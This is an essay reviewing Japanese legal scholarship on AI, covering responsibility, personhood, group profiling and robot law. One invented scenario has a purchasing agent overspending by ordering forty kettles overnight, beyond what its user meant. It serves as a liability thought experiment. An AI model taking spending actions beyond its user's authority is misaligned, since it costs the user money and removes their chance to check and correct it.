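A wish for punishment would be harder to satisfy. In *人工知能の罪* ("The Guilt of Artificial Intelligence"), the philosopher Hideaki Satō (佐藤英明) reports a view that deleting the program would satisfy society's desire for retribution. Others reply that punishment is pointless if the AI doesn't feel it as a burden, and that ordinary people would find the idea bizarre. Destroying a dangerous AI could still prevent further accidents, but according to a view Satō reports, a measure that carries no blame isn't a punishment.

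Ohya's prediction about trust is much less certain. The outline contains no evidence that people have lost confidence in the law for this reason, and strict liability and corporate fines have long been public. Perhaps the public is less attached to its doctrine than he thinks, or perhaps, as Ohya would say, people have tolerated these rules because there was always somebody to bow in apology. A survey of how victims react to different kinds of compensation and apology would help settle this.

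### A different kind of being

Ohya's 2017 article on the rights of animals and AI deals with essential personhood, and he summarises its argument in both the AGI article and the 2023 essay. Philosophers have traditionally looked for a trait that separates humans from animals. Choosing reason or language excludes some humans, such as permanently unconscious patients, while choosing the ability to suffer includes many animals, which makes eating meat hard to justify. AI raises the reverse problem, because it is already better than many people at reasoning and using language, but Ohya thinks it can't suffer.

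He therefore calls AI "althuman", meaning different in kind from us, while others call it superhuman. He credits this idea to a chapter on fallibility and vulnerability in *AIで変わる法と社会* (Iwanami, 2020), a collective book edited by Makoto Usami. NII's list of Ohya's books omits it.

We tend to believe a defendant who confesses, because people who lie usually do so to help themselves. An AI has no such motive, so we can't judge its statements in this way. Ohya reports that a chatbot asked about him may answer that he was a professional wrestler in the United States in the 1980s, and nothing in the wording shows that this is false. He wants records that show who made a generative AI produce something and what it had learned from. The injured pedestrian would need similar records to prove where the car's mistake came from.

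Ohya also sees a problem with punishing an AGI. Following Jeremy Bentham, he regards punishment as artificial pain that the state threatens to prevent the pain of crime. The threat works because people can be hurt and have limited time to live. Neither might be true of an AGI, and he leaves open what one could threaten it with. He adds that the problem is so serious because modern law starts from independent individuals. Communitarian and feminist thinkers have long replied that human beings depend on one another too, so the arrival of AGI might be a reason to revise how the law understands human beings.

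The available material from two other pieces adds little on this subject. The 2020 Keiso chapter is mainly about profiling. NII lists the 2024 article in the journal 人工知能 (vol. 39, pp. 409–416) under a title that translates roughly as "Credit, Trust, Entrustment: Sorting Out the Concepts of Responsibility and Explanation". Ohya gave a talk with the same title to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence in 2020.

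### An agent that buys forty kettles

As of 2026, people can let software agents spend money for them. In his RIKEN talk, Ohya had good reasons for wanting something similar. He expected insurers to use big data to write a separate contract for each customer. Consumer law protects people partly because they can't negotiate standard terms, and that justification may not hold once each customer has different terms. The computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa concluded that consumers would need their own AI agents, and Ohya agreed.

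The following case, which is not Ohya's, applies his ideas to such an agent. Aya, who bought a kettle in the earlier example, asks her agent to order another. The agent has learned that she likes bulk discounts, and overnight it buys forty kettles for 120,000 yen. The shop won't take them back.

If Aya and her agent count as one individual, as Ohya proposed in the talk, then Aya bought the kettles and has to pay. But this makes the user liable, an approach he had questioned in 2016. He could reply that Aya is more like a manager than a driver, since she doesn't have to watch every step. He points out that many people already have experience managing staff. By his test, she also needs a real opportunity to check and adjust what the agent does. She has one if the agent must ask her before it spends more than 10,000 yen. If it can empty her account while she sleeps, she doesn't, and the purchase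 isn't really hers.

Machine personhood makes more sense here than it did for the car. Ohya mentions the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, who discussed giving robots a limited legal capacity modelled on that of Roman slaves. A Roman master could set aside a fund for a slave to trade with, and generally answered for the slave's deals only up to the value of the fund. Aya's agent could have a fund of 20,000 yen. A shop can check the fund before it accepts an order and refuse if it is too small, but a pedestrian can't check a car's fund before an accident.

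The purse limits Aya's loss, but we still have to decide who should prevent the mistake. Suppose the developer's latest update makes ten thousand agents over-order on the same night. Each user sees only a strange delivery, while the developer can see the pattern and correct it. If liability is meant to make people prevent harm, as Ohya thinks, the developer should pay for most of the kettles.

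## How do his arguments compare with those of Shishido, Yamamoto and Shimpo?

Tatsuhiko Yamamoto wrote the chapter after Ohya's in the 2018 book. In the guide contrasting the two, Shishido says that Yamamoto also knows the individual of legal theory is a fiction, but asks how to keep it anyway.

### Yamamoto's objection to judging people by group

Under Article 13 of the Japanese constitution, the state must respect all people as individuals. Yamamoto divides this principle into four layers. The headings of his 2018 chapter name only the second and third, but he sets out all four in his other book of that year, *AIと憲法*, which Yokota summarises:

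1. human dignity, which the other layers presuppose
2. respect for the individual in a narrow sense, meaning freedom from the hold of groups
3. the dignity of the individual, meaning the autonomy to design one's own life without orders from anyone
4. respect for diversity, which results when people do respect individuals

Yamamoto regards the second and third as the core. In the 2018 chapter he spends about twelve pages on the second and four on the third.

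Yamamoto's main objection to AI belongs to the second layer. Suppose Aya, who bought the kettle in the earlier examples, applies for a job. The employer's software finds 200 former employees with a similar age, commute and browsing history, of whom 120 left within a year. It gives Aya a 60% risk of leaving, and the employer rejects her. (Yamamoto's scenario is also about job-hunting, but the numbers here are invented.) The figure may be accurate for the 200, but nobody has assessed Aya herself. Yamamoto calls such a group a segment, and argues that no collection of attributes adds up to a particular person.

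Employers judged applicants by group long before AI, for example by which university they attended. Yamamoto replies that a human recruiter used only a few facts, so a rejected applicant could usually guess the reason. Aya can't guess, and perhaps the employer can't either. If other employers use similar software, they may all reject her for years without telling her why, a situation Yamamoto calls a "virtual slum".

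Better predictions would help some people but require more data. Yamamoto thinks that people should be able to start their lives over, which is difficult if the software keeps all their past data. The constitution also forbids some distinctions that an insurer might find accurate, such as those based on inherited traits. So accuracy isn't enough for him, and he distinguishes statistical fairness from constitutional fairness.

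Yokota presented the book to a study group of public-law and politics scholars. Some were unconvinced and asked whether impersonal processing might be better when a statute fixes the conditions for a decision, since it leaves officials less room to be arbitrary. Yokota answered that officials sometimes have to consider circumstances that nobody can put into numbers. This seems right for child protection, for example, but less so for parking permits.

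### Keeping the fiction on purpose

Yamamoto's remedies are mostly rights for individuals. He discusses letting people move their data to another company, and "information banks" that pass on data according to a person's wishes. He praises the EU's data protection law, under which people can object to certain uses of their data and refuse important decisions made by machines alone.

These rights would help Aya if she knew that software had rejected her, but less in Ohya's cases, where she never learns that the shop has hidden the cheap kettle.

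Yamamoto has since worked on this problem with the computer scientist Fujio Toriumi. In *座談会 AIと法* (中島, 宍戸 and colleagues, 2023), a round table at the University of Tokyo, Toriumi explains their idea of "information health". Recommendation software shows people what they will click on, which pleases them and earns advertising money but may leave them badly informed. People can sometimes refuse tasty food for their health, so perhaps they could learn to do the same with information. Toriumi built a tool that showed Twitter users how narrow their circle was and whether only a few people were pushing a popular topic. It stopped working after the company began charging researchers for data, and he estimated that restarting it would cost about ten million yen a year.

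Ohya's criticism of nudges applies here too, since somebody who can't resist gossip may also give in and close the tool. But many people manage to eat less, and a measurement at least gives them something to act on.

Fumiko Kudō, who also wrote for both 2018 books, gives the better defence of the fiction. According to Yokota, Kudō's chapter on elections identifies two assumptions behind the free exchange of ideas: that people are strong enough to judge for themselves, and that freedom will make them happy. Ohya questions both. Kudō accepts that they don't describe people as they are, but thinks this is why we need institutions to support them. The age of majority is an example, though not one Kudō gives. A person's judgement doesn't change on the day they turn eighteen, but because the law will treat them as an adult from then on, schools have a reason to teach them about contracts beforehand.

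On this view, evidence that people are easy to manipulate is a reason to work harder to maintain the fiction. Kudō warns that a society that gave up self-determination might be very attractive and still turn out worse. Kudō proposes that people should at least be able to choose between digital environments, even if they can't follow how each one influences them, but admits that it is unclear who would provide or enforce that choice.

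Ohya's test, that people need a real opportunity to check and adjust what an AI does, is not far from this. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do than Shishido's contrast suggests. Their larger disagreement is about groups. According to KAKEN, in one of the two models in his current project, Ohya wants people to resist manipulation by organising. A users' union could bargain with a shop better than Aya can, but she would have to accept decisions she had voted against. Someone who values freedom from control by groups as much as Yamamoto does would want to know how she could leave the union.

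### Shishido and AI as a tool

Shishido's own chapter in the 2018 book is mainly a survey. He defines robots and AI, discusses the singularity and the government's plans for Society 5.0, and goes through the risks. Near the end he considers whether AI will cause a paradigm shift in law.

Shishido took a clearer position in 2021, when he described the 2020 round-table book for the University of Tokyo. He wrote that society must maintain values such as freedom and fairness as long as AI remains a "tool" of humans, however well it learns and reasons. At the 2023 round table he drew the legal conclusion that responsibility must ultimately rest with a human being, who might be the developer, a company, an employee or the user. He suggested extending the law of agency, which already covers people who act for others.

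Ohya's doubts are compatible with part of this argument. If a shop's software hides cheap kettles, the software is the shop's tool, and Shishido can hold the shop responsible without deciding whether Aya is autonomous. Calling the software a tool implies that a human must be responsible, but it doesn't settle whether Aya should pay for a kettle she was steered into buying. Ohya asks why a particular human should be held responsible.

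Shishido saw this gap himself and said at the round table that lawyers need to discuss what it means for responsibility to belong to a person, which they can't do without philosophers and scientists. He complained that Japan has no place for such a discussion, although he had by then spent two years discussing AI with Ohya. The moderator, the philosopher Takahiro Nakajima, went further and argued that lawyers still rely on an idea of the human being from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

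Shishido also gave an example that makes his own principle look weak. A small town with too few staff might use AI to decide who gets a benefit, and refuse somebody because "the AI said so". A human official would still be formally responsible, but if the official can only repeat the AI's result, the town has lost the ability to make exceptions, which Ohya values in human administration.

### Contracts and crimes

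The chapters on existing law start from narrower problems. Makiko Kimura begins with automated trading and then goes back to simpler machines. When somebody buys a drink from a vending machine, no human seller agrees to that particular sale, but lawyers can say that the owner agreed in advance by filling the machine and setting the price. This explanation becomes harder to use as the machine makes more of the decisions, so Kimura moves on to computer networks and to American and German views on whether a computer can be an agent. According to Shishido's guide, Kimura examines soberly whether to extend the rules on agents and legal persons to AI.

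Kimura asks how far familiar rules can be extended, whereas Ohya asks what purpose those rules were meant to serve. In the case of the forty kettles from the last section, a court would probably begin with Kimura's question. It would need Ohya's only if the familiar rules gave no answer or one that seemed unfair.

Shin'ya Fukamachi covers self-driving cars in criminal law. He separates cars that still need a human driver in emergencies from those that don't. For the second group, he considers the guilt of the AI and then of the designer. He ends with robots as victims, under headings about human feelings and close relationships with people. Shishido compares the protection he has in mind to that of pets.

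If someone smashes an old man's robot dog, the law could punish this more severely than damage to a toaster because of what the dog meant to its owner. It could do so without giving the dog rights or deciding whether it can suffer. This is a modest alternative to both of Ohya's kinds of personhood, but it wouldn't protect a robot that nobody was attached to.

In his chapter on criminal justice, Hiroki Sasakura asks, next to a passage on predicting reoffending, whether the "new school" of criminal law is returning. Ohya recalled the old dispute involving that school in his 2017 debate with Andō.

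### The round tables of 2018 to 2020

The 2020 book, *AIと社会と法*, had a different format. Shishido, Ohya, the commercial lawyer Sōichirō Kozuka and the computer scientist Ichirō Satō were the permanent members, and researchers or practitioners joined them as guests. Shishido chaired, while Satō explained the technology and found suitable speakers. The library record lists the liability of professionals and cybersecurity among the topics. A late chapter on "fake and real" deals with identifying both people and information, a subject close to Ohya's later interest in records of what AI has produced.

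Shishido praises Ohya and Kozuka as distinguished debaters unafraid to go beyond their own fields, but he doesn't attribute any argument to either. He answers the question in the book's subtitle, whether a paradigm shift will occur, by saying that AI affects every field of law and that lawyers must renew themselves. That sounds more like reform than a new paradigm.

The Japan Association of Legal Philosophy also took AI and law as the theme of a 2024 meeting, which Ohya introduced. Yokota wrote the chapter on regulation in the 2018 book, but Yokota's review of *AIと憲法* does not mention Ohya or compare his chapter with Yamamoto's.

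### Shimpo and the dispute over robot law

Fumio Shimpo is the main Japanese advocate of robot law among these scholars. He argued for it at a forum in November 2016, and Digital Hollywood University's journal published a report of the session under his name, *ロボットと人工知能の普及と法的課題* (新保, 2017). He said most people hardly care about computer viruses but will care when one infects their car. Product liability covers a defective robot but not information by itself, so it may not apply when an AI makes a bad decision. He thought lawyers had not even drawn up a systematic list of the problems.

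In his July 2018 slides, *AI、ロボット、IoT及びビッグデータの活用における消費者保護をめぐる諸課題について* (新保, 2018), Shimpo wrote that passing a law called "robot law" was not the aim. He also called it a misunderstanding to treat liability for accidents as the main legal issue. He wanted Japan to help write the rules early, because whoever writes them gains an advantage.

In October 2015 Shimpo proposed eight principles for robots. The first two, putting humans first and obeying orders, resemble Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The third is confidentiality. The last five (use limitation, safety, openness, individual participation and responsibility) have almost the same names in Japanese as five of the OECD's 1980 privacy principles. Shimpo, a vice-chair of an OECD working party on security and privacy, was applying to robots a method that had worked for personal data.

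By the end of 2019 Shimpo was less satisfied with AI principles. In *ＡＩ原則は機能するか？* (新保, 2019) he counted about ten organisations in Japan that had published their own, predicted a boom in 2020, and feared that many would copy the text of existing ones. He now wanted to move such matters into legislation.

Takato Natsui of Meiji University is more sceptical. In *アシモフの原則の終焉* (夏井, 2017), he argues that law is a device for controlling things, so it makes no sense to discuss norms for something we cannot control. Shishido reports Natsui's view that a truly strong AI would be like a god, beyond human law. Susumu Hirano draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. The publicity for his book, *ロボット法* (平野), describes a field of robot law built around the fact that robots can be uncontrollable and opaque. A second, enlarged edition came out in 2024 (平野, 2025, *AI法案とAI制度研究会*).

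Natsui's argument works against rules addressed to the machine but is weaker against rules for people, since a government that can't predict what a car will do can still make its manufacturer recall it. Shishido thought the dispute was about deeper differences, such as how much lawyers value continuity with the past and whether they should look for problems or solve them. The 2018 book was officially neutral, but Yokota's chapter in it already divides "robot and AI law" into a general and a special part, as textbooks do with established fields.

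### Has either answered the other?

Shimpo and Ohya had plenty of opportunities to compare their views. Both wrote for the 2017 Kobundo book, where Shimpo contributed a chapter on personal data and joined a round table, according to his project report for that year (新保). The project, on future institutions for AI and robots, ran a study group where 26 people spoke in a year. Fukamachi spoke at a related session on robot law, and two of Ohya's fellow editors of the 2020 Keiso book wrote for a journal feature the project organised. Shimpo also supervised the Japanese translation of Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots*, *ロボット法* (2018). In 2016, Ohya had mentioned that book's idea of giving robots a purse like a Roman slave's.

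Ohya's and Shimpo's arguments are closest on legal personhood. At the 2016 forum Shimpo suggested recognising an "AI person" with duties as well as rights. If a company replaces its staff with AI, the AI could pay the taxes the staff used to pay. Ohya would call this instrumental personhood and have no objection in principle. But the money would come from the company, so the government could tax the company directly. Shimpo's list of duties also includes having one's children educated, which would hardly apply to robots.

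A year later, in the outline of a talk called *ＡＩ・ロボット技術の進化に向けた社会・法制度の共創* (新保, 2017), he divided the question more carefully into the capacity to hold rights, the mental capacity to understand what one is doing, and the capacity to make binding transactions alone. A baby has only the first, so lawmakers could in theory let an AI hold rights without pretending that it understands what it is doing. But he still described AI and robots as nothing more than tools at present in the abstract of a later article, *The Principal Japanese AI and Robot Law* (新保, 2018).

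Ohya and Shimpo have not really answered each other. In his principle that robots must obey orders, Shimpo assumes that the person giving them knows what they want. If a shop has spent months shaping what Aya wants, her kitchen robot can obey her perfectly and still serve the shop. Putting humans first doesn't solve this, because the shopkeeper is human too. But Ohya gives robot manufacturers very little practical guidance. An engineer could begin to design for confidentiality or safety, but not for the prospect of a society without persons.

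Shimpo's recent work is closer to Ohya's question. He manages a project on avatars under a government research programme that aims to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050. One of the programme's targets for 2030 is for one person to be able to operate ten or more avatars on a single task, as fast and accurately as if there were only one. In the foreword to *人間中心の知的財産法* (斉藤, 2025), a book from the project, Kunifumi Saitō writes that "human-centred" is a pleasant slogan that also reveals how anxious people are to find somebody responsible. He thinks scholars must re-examine the human being who supposedly judges and decides.

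One contributor, Yūsuke Tachibana, considers the reverse case, in which several people operate one avatar and together infringe a patent. Each may have carried out only part of the invention. The avatar looks like one individual, but a court would have to identify the separate people operating it.
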